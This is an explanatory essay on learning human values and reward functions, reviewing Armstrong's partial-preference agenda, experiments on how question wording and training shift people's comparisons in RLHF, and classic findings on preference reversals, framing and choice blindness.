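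Knowing the whole process behind a person's answers doesn't always reveal what they value. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then press another. Flipping the switch may force the machine to give up the button it prefers, free it to press the one it always preferred, or change its preference. A question's wording could act like the switch. Suppose Rosa favours need when a question mentions hungry families, and food saved when it mentions rotting salad. Either wording might be misleading her or helping her overcome a habit, or each might remind her of something she really cares about.

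### When the person has never worked it out

Many methods assume that the person knows their true reward function and is trying to satisfy it. *Learning (meta-)preferences* criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. If someone says they want to finish a piece of work and then puts it off all evening, the machine could treat either their words or their behaviour as the mistake, and the post argues that nothing in the method favours one interpretation over the other.

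Armstrong also objects that if a machine believes people know their own reward function, it will stop asking too soon. He imagines a machine that asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and says yes when asked if they are sure. If the machine believes people know their reward function, it will then set about making the person rich. If it instead assumes that the person had only a simplified picture in mind, it will ask about cases where money comes without the things that usually go with it. For example, would they want to be rich if there were nothing to buy and everyone despised them?

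The information-gain measure that Mindermann and colleagues use to choose questions would not correct this. Suppose a learner gives Rosa's card a 50 per cent chance of being right and assumes that she knows whether it is and answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. Her first yes raises the probability to 0.95. If the learner treats "Are you sure?" as a new question, a second yes raises it to 0.997. Less than 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain, so by this measure no further question about the card looks worthwhile. Yet Rosa may never have considered a pantry that goes without food because it is usually closed when the van arrives, and her two answers contain no information about that case.

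### Partial preferences

Armstrong's own proposal, developed in a series of posts and a research agenda in 2019, starts from the normative assumption that what a person wants at a given moment is whatever they judge to be better in their mental picture of a situation. People can lie about what they want or fail to act on it, but he argues that when they knowingly lie, their words differ from this inner judgement.

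He calls each such judgement a partial preference. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come. Their mental picture contains the film, themselves and the friend's presence or absence. The preference is partial because almost everything else in the world could change without affecting it, and because it is only one of the person's many preferences.

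*One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a simple formal model of how people judge situations they imagine. It treats a mental picture as a set of properties, each of which can take various values. A judgement compares two combinations of values and returns a number. Its sign shows which combination the person thinks is better, and its size shows how strongly they feel. For example, someone who values honesty might picture two versions of the same gossip about their friends, differing only in whether one friend believes something false, and judge the version with the false belief to be worse.

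A person has few of these judgements in mind at any one time. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their politics or their taste in music, although they could if asked. The learner therefore needs a way to bring out such judgements without creating them.

### One short question

A one-step hypothetical is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that would make the person imagine a situation and judge it. They don't have to say anything, because only the judgement matters. The learner considers a very large number of possible prompts over perhaps a week and estimates how the person would react to each one if it came first. No reaction therefore depends on an earlier prompt, and the learner has little opportunity to change the person's values while learning them.

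Some prompts would raise problems that are new to the person. Armstrong suggests asking whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a living tribe of them. The answer goes one step beyond the person's everyday opinions but does not require imagining how they would think if they were wiser or had studied the subject for years.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. In theory, the learner knows what the person would answer at many different times and to many wordings of the question. The prices vary widely, with an average of about 5.5, but they follow a pattern. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the question describes the violin, accurately, as "handmade".

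The average is then only one possible answer. The data contain fewer evening prices, so the learner could give them more weight, which would raise the result a little. The answer could also depend on whether the person's morning, midday or evening self represents them best, and on whether they have a strong and genuine preference for handmade things or just a passing fondness for the word "handmade". Choosing between these answers would require information about the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences and how they make decisions.

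In practice, Armstrong expects that the learner could ask one or perhaps two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It would have to infer the rest from their reactions to other things. Suppose the person offers 8 for the violin, in the evening, after hearing that it is handmade. If evenings usually add 2 to the prices they give and the word "handmade" adds 1, the learner can estimate a price of 5 without those effects. But this doesn't show whether 5 is more truly their price than 8. If they care about handmade things, the learner should subtract only the evening effect, which gives 6.

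A commenter called tailcalled asked why the later answers should count as the tainted ones, since people usually think opinions improve with thought. This is a serious objection for reward queries. If Ben had never considered pantries that go weeks without a delivery, his first reaction would leave them out, and a method that favours first reactions would leave them out too.

Armstrong wants to stay close to the starting point because reflection can lead almost anywhere. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes a version of himself who wants to become more compassionate. He extends his compassion in stages until he values insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes humanity to protect the mountains. Each step seems to him like an improvement. This extreme example is a better argument against unlimited reflection than against giving Ben five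 minutes to think.

Another reader, Avturchin, asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal a hidden preference or force people to invent one, which they might then defend to stay consistent. Armstrong expected a bit of both. He thought answers to unfamiliar questions would contradict one another more than answers to ordinary ones, but in patterns that would still give the learner information. He did not think later rationalisation was relevant, since the questions are hypothetical and people do not have to live with their answers.

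That reply depends on how well a learner can predict answers to questions it never asks, which it would presumably have to learn from questions people did answer. If 100 dispatchers each answered one of ten questions, every question would have ten fresh answers, all from different people. The learner could estimate what dispatchers think on average but could not observe how any one dispatcher contradicts herself, which is the pattern the violin example relies on.

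### Combining preferences that conflict

Once the learner has estimated a person's partial preferences, it groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. For example, liking a particular film with a particular friend becomes part of a more general preference about films and company. The learner then puts the preferences on a common scale, weights each by how strongly the person holds it, and adds them up. Armstrong's scale assigns 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the average outcome.

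Suppose Rosa has one partial preference for meeting need and another for saving food, and holds the first 2.5 times as strongly as the second. A third pantry can now take the salad. It is nearly as needy as the distant one, and almost all the food would get there fresh. The need scores are 2, 9 and 7, with an average of 6, so the third pantry gets (7 − 6) / (9 − 6) = 0.33 for need. It gets 0.5 for food saved, so its total is 2.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 = 1.33, the highest of the three. The last column shows the totals if the learner also counts throwing the salad away as a possible outcome.

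| Outcome | Need | Food saved | Total with three outcomes | Total with four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 10 | −2.33 | −0.39 |
| Distant pantry | 9 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Third pantry | 7 | 9 | 1.33 | 2.14 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0 | – | −4.00 |

Adding the scores finds a compromise when there are three outcomes, as Armstrong hopes it usually will. Including a fourth makes the distant pantry win, because the extra outcome changes the averages and therefore the scale. This happens even though Rosa would never throw the salad away and her preferences have not changed. Armstrong says he has found no scale with all the properties he would like. He also accepts that small changes in the procedure can greatly change the outcome, and claims only that a good procedure should never turn an acceptable outcome into a disastrous one, a standard that either pantry would meet.

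*Learning (meta-)preferences* recounts a story about Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. Many people would call the switch a mistake. But the post also mentions a diner who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. That choice depends on the largest slice, which the diner would not take, yet it seems reasonable. Whether an unchosen option should affect a choice is therefore a question about the person's meta-preferences.

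In Armstrong's plan, meta-preferences can override the default rules. Someone who wants to lose weight but also wants a slice of cake may prefer that their long-term goals count for more, and the learner should then follow that preference. A separate rule covers preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, and is designed so that none of them loses too much. But the learner has to discover the meta-preferences, and *Learning (meta-)preferences* warns that the questions the learner chooses can influence which ones a person endorses.

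The result is a single utility function because Armstrong wants something stable. A person without one might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and then be tempted to swap back, so what they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later challenged this argument's assumption that people and machines should conform to expected utility theory. Armstrong answered in the interview that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences, including a preference for letting the order of offers decide.

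That flexibility creates a problem, which also appears in the comments on *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A reader objected that someone might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, contradicting the model's assumption that a judgement has a definite direction. Armstrong replied that the preference was conditional on circumstances. The reader accepted this but worried that other hidden conditions would be just as easy to miss. The learner could also find too many conditions. If it explains every reversal with a condition, Rosa can never contradict herself, and the learner is again assuming the greedy planner, under which whatever she does is what she wants.

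### Too many parts made by hand

Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, liked the plan more than most but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early work on image recognition, in which researchers specified what a program should look for. Larger models with more computing power and far less human design eventually outperformed those programs. Researchers call this the bitter lesson, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

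Armstrong answered in the interview that the lesson applies where one can measure success. A researcher can check whether a program has recognised a cat, and keep whatever design works best. A person's reward function can't be checked this way, since anyone who had the correct one to compare with would already have solved the problem. More data can't distinguish between interpretations that all fit it, so he adds restrictions by hand to exclude the ones likely to end badly. His argument follows from the theorem and is a good answer to the idea that computing power alone would be enough, but it doesn't show that his particular restrictions are the right ones.

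Steiner's other objections are harder to answer. He suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in the first stage, where a machine has to identify both a person's judgement and the mental picture behind it. He also doubted that people can reliably say how a machine should combine their preferences, because they often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

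A commenter on his post proposed a simpler method. The machine would find every reasonable way to generalise from what people had said, invent cases where these generalisations conflict, and ask about those cases until few possibilities remained. Steiner replied that the questions the machine is most uncertain about could be the ones people find hardest, and that people might answer them with unjustified confidence.

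The commenter's method closely resembles active inverse reward design, which predicts random answers only when two options have nearly equal rewards. Steiner's reply points to a weakness in this assumption, since a question can also be hard because the person has never thought about anything like it. If the candidate reward functions disagree sharply about such a question, the learner will predict a reliable answer and may choose that question over all others.

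Armstrong regards these unfamiliar cases as the main difficulty. Contradictory answers can be weighed against each other, but sometimes the person has no partial preference about the case. His example is an elected leader who begins to act like a dictator. People may believe both in resisting tyranny and in accepting election results, and which belief they apply can depend on what they hear first. He therefore thinks a powerful machine should avoid futures so strange that people's moral categories no longer clearly apply.

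He continued the work in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. After working through the example, he thought there might be a cleaner way to combine these preferences. In the 2019 interview, he stood by his estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the whole approach could succeed and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

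One problem Armstrong left open concerns the last step, when the machine shows the person the finished result. He expects most people to reject it or want to change it, however accurate it is, because a machine gave it to them. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, most participants felt well represented, but they had seen only a short card, which they had usually helped to write. So a "no" to "Is this your reward function?" may be as hard to interpret as a "yes".

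## An experiment on the wording of the question

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs an assumption about how people turn their rewards into answers. Researchers can test such an assumption by teaching people a reward function, asking questions about it, and seeing whether a learner recovers it from the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They changed the instructions and the questions to make people's answers fit the assumption, whereas most researchers would look for an assumption that fits people better. Their April 2026 revision reports five experiments.

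### A game with known rewards

Players drive a van across a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock takes 1 away. Participants learned these rules on practice maps that each taught one or two. They then looked at pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, on another map and said which path in each pair was better.

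The learning program received the answers but not the rules. The researchers had a simulated van plan its route with the reward function the program inferred, then scored the van by the real rules. Random driving scored 0 and perfect driving scored 1, and they called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. They discarded the answers of anyone who did badly in a quiz about the game or who preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not.

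### Three accounts of a choice

Most of the paths end before the game is over. Someone comparing two paths may count only the points collected so far, or may also think about what the van could do next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three accounts of what people compare.

- **Partial return** is the reward collected along the path.
- **Segment regret** measures the quality of the decisions. For each move, it takes the best expected total available before the move and subtracts the best expected total available once the van has chosen that move. It then adds up these losses.
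- **Change in expected return** is the reward collected, plus the best expected total from where the path ends, minus the best expected total from where it began.

With V(s) for the best expected total from state s, and Q(s, a) for the same total when the next action is a, the definitions are:

partial return = sum of r(sₜ, aₜ)

segment regret = sum of [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

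Segment regret describes one path under one reward function, so it is different from minimax regret. All three accounts use the noisily rational model and differ only in the number that goes into it.

The paper illustrates the disagreement with a coin and a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, the coin gives 1 and the goal gives 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. One path goes three moves directly away from the goal and collects the coin on the third move. The other goes three moves towards the goal. The van can collect the coin only once.

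| | Coin path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best total still to come | 42 | 48 |
| Best final total | 40 | 45 |
| Segment regret | 5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 |

If people compare partial returns, the coin path is better by 1, and at β = 1 they will choose it 73 per cent of the time. If they compare segment regret or change in expected return, the goal path is better by 5, and they will choose it more than 99 per cent of the time.

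Without chance events, change in expected return is segment regret with the sign reversed, so the two accounts always agree. They can disagree when luck is involved, as in another version of the game where a van that enters a tunnel comes out of a different one at random. Suppose the van is four moves from the goal, where the best total is 46, and entering a tunnel loses no points but brings it out either 2 or 20 moves from the goal with equal probability. The best totals from those exits are 48 and 30, which average 39, so entering the tunnel has a regret of 7 wherever the van comes out. But if it comes out two moves from the goal, its change in expected return is +2. Driving one move towards the goal scores 0 on both measures. Someone judging decisions would therefore prefer the drive, while someone judging outcomes would prefer the lucky tunnel.

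Developers training chatbots mostly ask people to judge one reply at a time, which largely removes the differences between these accounts. The choice of account matters more for tasks with many steps.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed segment regret as an alternative to partial return, which was then the usual assumption. They compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that has just escaped the wall with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing yet, but most people would prefer to be in the scraped car. They also collected 1,812 answers from 50 people who had learned the delivery game. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and segment regret 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.57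 for the answers people actually gave, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Segment regret fits better, but both accounts leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

### How an unchanged reward comes out wrong

Suppose a participant knows that the coin is worth 1 point, judges paths by the quality of the decisions, and chooses the goal path. The learner assumes that she compares partial returns. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to each of two candidate reward functions, one in which a coin adds 1 point and one in which it subtracts 1.

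If coins add a point, the reward collected on the coin path is 1 higher than on the goal path, and she should choose the goal path with probability 0.27. If coins take a point away, it is 1 lower, and the probability is 0.73. Her answer therefore lowers the probability of the true reward function to 0.27. Five such answers would lower it to less than 0.01. The learner would then assign a probability of more than 0.99 to coins taking a point away, even though she has made no mistake and still thinks the coin is worth having.

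A learner that assumed segment regret would have concluded almost nothing about the coin, because the goal path is a much better decision under both candidates. If she had counted points and chosen the coin path, the learner would have tended to overestimate how much she values coins, because that path is a good decision only if the coin is worth at least 6, enough to offset three moves out and three moves back.

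Some misreadings do little harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what a learner infers when people answer by segment regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return. If the learner can give every action in every state its own number, it ends up with the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. In the example, a move towards the goal gets 0, a move away gets −2, and the move away that collects the coin gets −1. These are not the rewards, but a machine that treats them as rewards will still drive to the goal. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative advantages, so the machine gets the highest total only by always taking a best action.

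This partly answers Regan and Boutilier's worry about confusing immediate reward with long-term value. The numbers already account for future consequences, and the machine counts those again when it plans, yet it chooses correctly. But this result depends on the numbers being exact. If errors give a loop (a route that returns to its start) a small positive total, the machine may gain by going round it forever. Knox and colleagues therefore consider it simpler and better to skip the planning and take the action with the highest inferred number. The numbers also apply to only one map. If the goal moved to the other side of town, the machine would still avoid what used to be the wrong direction.

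### Showing a score and teaching a rule

In their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people each path's partial return, 43 people its segment regret, and 42 people only the paths. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but the answers of both groups that saw them shifted strongly towards the number they saw. The experiment tested only whether people's answers could be shifted, since a designer who can display these numbers must already have the reward function.

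The next experiment used methods that a designer could apply in practice. Ten people learned to compare paths by their "score so far", which is partial return. Another ten learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two paths from the same starting point exactly as segment regret does. Both groups practised with feedback and also learned how not to choose. For example, the researchers told the partial-return group not to pick a path because the van might score more later. A control group of ten learned no rule. The trained groups then answered a question that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so they differed from the control group in both training and wording. Both trained groups followed their rules significantly more often than the control group did.

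A designer who wants to discover someone's rewards can't train them on the task itself using feedback based on those rewards. Three more groups of ten therefore trained in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game with different rewards, where an ordinary move subtracted 5 and a gold nugget added 3. The partial-return rule carried over to the new game, but the segment-regret rule did not. People who had learned the segment-regret rule found it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty at 2.4 out of 7 compared with 1.2, and felt less able to work out the quantity they were meant to compare. The researchers suspect fatigue, and also point out that untrained people's answers already agreed with segment regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

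The table gives the share of answers that an error-free version of each account would have predicted. The last column compares the reward functions inferred from the two sets of answers.

| What changed | Intended account | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change | Significant shift | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | Better |
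| Number on screen | Segment regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then new game | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | Better |
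| Question only | Segment regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question only, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
| Question only, with chance | Segment regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

### Changing only the question

Training takes time, and some quantities are hard to explain. The cheapest change is to the question itself. Three groups of nine people learned the game in the same way, with no rule for comparing paths, and then each group saw a different wording:

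- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage segment regret.

The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on which to use. Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift (p < 0.05), and the shift was small. People who saw that question still seemed to partly consider where each path left the van. The question about decision-making made no detectable difference.

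These changes are more than a framing effect because they also alter the meaning of the question. A person can say, without contradicting herself, that the coin path has better immediate outcomes and that she prefers the goal path. Problems arise when a learner treats both answers as the same kind of evidence.

The researchers repeated the test in the game with tunnels, with ten people per group. They kept the neutral question and the one about decision-making, and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to compare changes in expected return. Neither the decision-making question nor the new one moved answers significantly towards its intended account, but the new one did move them significantly towards segment regret (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). A designer who trusted the new wording would have set up the learner to expect answers based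 on changes in expected return, when the wording had moved answers towards segment regret.

The evidence on wording is weak. In the first wording test, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the remaining 27 probably understood it better than most people would. They wanted ten people per group, but for one question they could not find a tenth soon enough to be confident that the pool of volunteers had not changed. Their main statistical test treated more than 400 pairs of answers as independent, although each person had given about 50. One or two people with an unusual approach could therefore cause much of a difference between groups. Repeating the test with a few hundred people, and counting each person once, would show whether the effect of "immediate outcomes" is real.

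### Conformity and accuracy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a good argument for influencing people's answers. Any account of human choice will fit some people badly, so what the learner assumes will always differ from what people do. A designer can narrow this gap by changing the learner's assumptions or by influencing how people answer. Asking people to follow an account they don't naturally follow also makes sense if it is easier to compute with or comes with better guarantees. In eight of the ten comparisons in the table, the learner more often inferred a near-optimal reward function from the influenced answers, although the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test.

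The objection is that people can conform to an account without revealing their rewards more accurately. In the training experiment, for example, people who learned the partial-return rule followed it well, but the reward functions inferred from their answers performed poorly. The likely cause is a weakness of partial return that Knox and colleagues had identified earlier. If every move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, two paths of three moves would each score 6 points more, so the comparison between them would not change. But the van could then earn points forever by never making its delivery. Comparing a path that reaches the goal early with a longer one can expose the error, but the training experiment had too few such pairs. When the researchers added 50 of them, with simulated answers, the inferred rewards improved.

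The result for segment regret in the spaceship game also does not fit the theory well. Training did not change people's conformity, yet the inferred rewards were better. The training may have improved the answers in a way that the measures of conformity did not capture, or the graphs may partly reflect chance.

Participants in the original training experiment had doubts about partial return. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and averaged 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for segment regret. This hardly matters in a game, because the points are the reward function and people can count them correctly even if they think that's a poor way to choose a path. But a food-rescue dispatcher has no list of points. To judge a week of deliveries by immediate outcomes alone, she first has to separate each delivery's immediate reward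 from its long-term value. She could follow the rule perfectly using values she made up just to answer the question.

According to the researchers, their methods change how people express a reward function but not the function itself. They argue that if the methods had simply taught people the rules of the game better, one group's answers should have fitted every account best, which did not happen. The argument is reasonable for a game in which everyone has passed a quiz on the rules, but we can't conclude from it that training would leave a dispatcher's own values unchanged. A designer also needs the true reward function to measure conformity, so outside a game they would have no direct way to notice that a question had moved people towards the wrong account, as happened with the tunnels.

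A more modest use of these results, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest as future work, is to ask people more than one question and tell the learner which question each answer belongs to. For example, someone comparing outcomes can reveal that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the same person judging decisions can reveal that buying the ticket was a bad idea. The learner needs both facts, and asking both questions avoids using one answer as a substitute for the other.

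### Beliefs about the map and the driver

Segment regret and change in expected return both depend on what the van could do next, so a person's answers also depend on what she believes about the game. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone watching a robot look for treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a path that goes left. A learner that assumes she chooses by segment regret and has the same information about the map as it does will infer that she values something on the left.

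Marklund and Van Roy's remedy changes only what the learner assumes about the person's answers. The learner assumes that the person judges each path by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. It infers the rewards and the estimates separately, so the person's mistake about the map affects the inferred estimates rather than the inferred rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers a reward function that matches what the person wants. The method also works if people answer by partial return, whereas a learner that assumes partial return generally fails if people answer by bootstrapped return. The theorem requires the person's choices between paths to follow consistently from some picture of the future, so it does not cover someone who pictures a different future each time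 the question changes.

People may also have beliefs about the machine's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one, after which the machine must make another decision that wins or loses 10. Someone who expects the machine to get that decision wrong 20 per cent of the time values the risky option at 6, while someone who expects 60 per cent values it at −2 and chooses the safe option. Both want the machine to win, but a learner that assumes people are imagining a perfect machine will predict that both choose the risky option, and may interpret the cautious answer as a lack of interest in winning.

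To test whether such beliefs affect real answers, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

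People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only the answers people gave with the highest confidence. It also averaged each person's answers before comparing the groups, so it did not treat one person's many answers as independent. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the wording test that something other than the reward function can change people's comparisons. However, nobody had taught these participants a reward function, so the researchers had to infer from the random assignment that the groups' values were alike.

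Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge behaviour by what the machine will be able to do after training. In a simulation, a machine had to reach a goal near some cliffs, and a program compared paths in place of a human. Accurate beliefs about the machine's control usually helped in these tests. When half of its moves were random, comparisons that allowed for this led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for comparisons that assumed perfect control. But when only a tenth of its moves were random, assuming perfect control led to a better score than the accurate belief, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

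They suggest telling people about the machine's known limitations, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves. This also influences answers, but unlike a rule such as "choose the path with the highest score so far", it gives them information that a designer can check without knowing people's reward functions.

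## Do people recognise and repeat their own answers?

In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave each question to a different group, so they couldn't test whether individuals contradict themselves. Psychologists have tested this more directly, either by asking the same people about the same options in two ways or by showing people an answer to see whether they recognise it as their own. Combining several answers works only if people would give the same answers again, and asking people to confirm a statement helps only when they notice that it is wrong.

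### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

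Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. This is inconsistent, because someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. They had also rated the strength of each preference, and the ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so they had not been indifferent. The table gives the results for six pairs of bets.

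| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Random errors cannot explain these figures. Suppose the same true preference governs both tasks, and students make mistakes at a fixed rate in each. Let p be the share of cases in which the true preference is for the safe bet, and a, b, c and d the four shares in the table, read row by row. Lichtenstein and Slovic's model then implies:

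p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. With that p, the two kinds of contradiction should be equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and then adjust it downwards, but not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Changing the amount to win affected only people's prices, and changing the amount to lose affected only their choices. The students in this experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, which kept prices lower and made contradictions less common. Their prices contradicted 51 per cent of their choices of the safe bet, compared with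 83 per cent in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before each final one. Eleven still contradicted themselves. In a transcript of an interview with Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student contradicted himself in the same way three times. Each time, he chose a near-certain win of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, but put a higher price on the long shot. He priced the near-certain win at 400 points every time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers.

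A trader could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the bet the student prefers, and then buy that bet from him for 400. The student would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. If milder persuasion failed, the experimenters described a trade like this to the men who had contradicted themselves. Nine of the eleven eventually changed an answer. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt.

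If we asked this student the same question again, he would seem very reliable. A learner that used his choices would infer that the near-certain win has the higher reward, and one that used his prices would infer the opposite. If it used both and assumed no errors, no reward function would fit his answers. A learner could have the same problem if it mixed comparisons of deliveries with questions such as "Is this delivery worth at least 15?" To judge a delivery against a number, a dispatcher might start from the number of meals and adjust too little for the chance that the food spoils.

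The effect extends beyond students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Preferences can also reverse when only the description of the options changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that one programme would save 200 people, and that the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and that the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and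 a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain programme, although its consequences were the same.

No student answered both versions, so the study does not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 per cent of people would have answered the two versions differently. If a learner treated each group as one noisily rational person with β = 1, it would infer from the first group that the certain programme's reward was 0.94 higher than the alternative's, and from the second that it was 1.27 lower. In this model, changing the wording affects the answers as much as changing the difference in reward by 2.2.

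Describing a decision in stages can have a similar effect. In another problem, 85 people imagined a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. They had to choose in advance whether, if it continued, they would get $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, which are the same two options once the two stages are combined. Only 42 per cent chose the $30. A question about one step of a machine's behaviour may therefore get a different answer from a question about the whole sequence of steps.

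People can show a framing effect even when they have a clear preference. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 per cent) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better either way, but only 3 per cent of people made them. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one.

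All these people presumably wanted more money, but asking about the decisions separately hid that preference. The disease problem has no such obvious answer. If someone prefers the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths, we can't tell from the two answers which one is the mistake. They may have had no earlier preference to misreport, and instead constructed one from whatever the wording brought to mind.

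### Explaining a choice they had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people recognise their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was at most 26 per cent including people who reported noticing later. People were no better at spotting the swap when the two faces looked very different.

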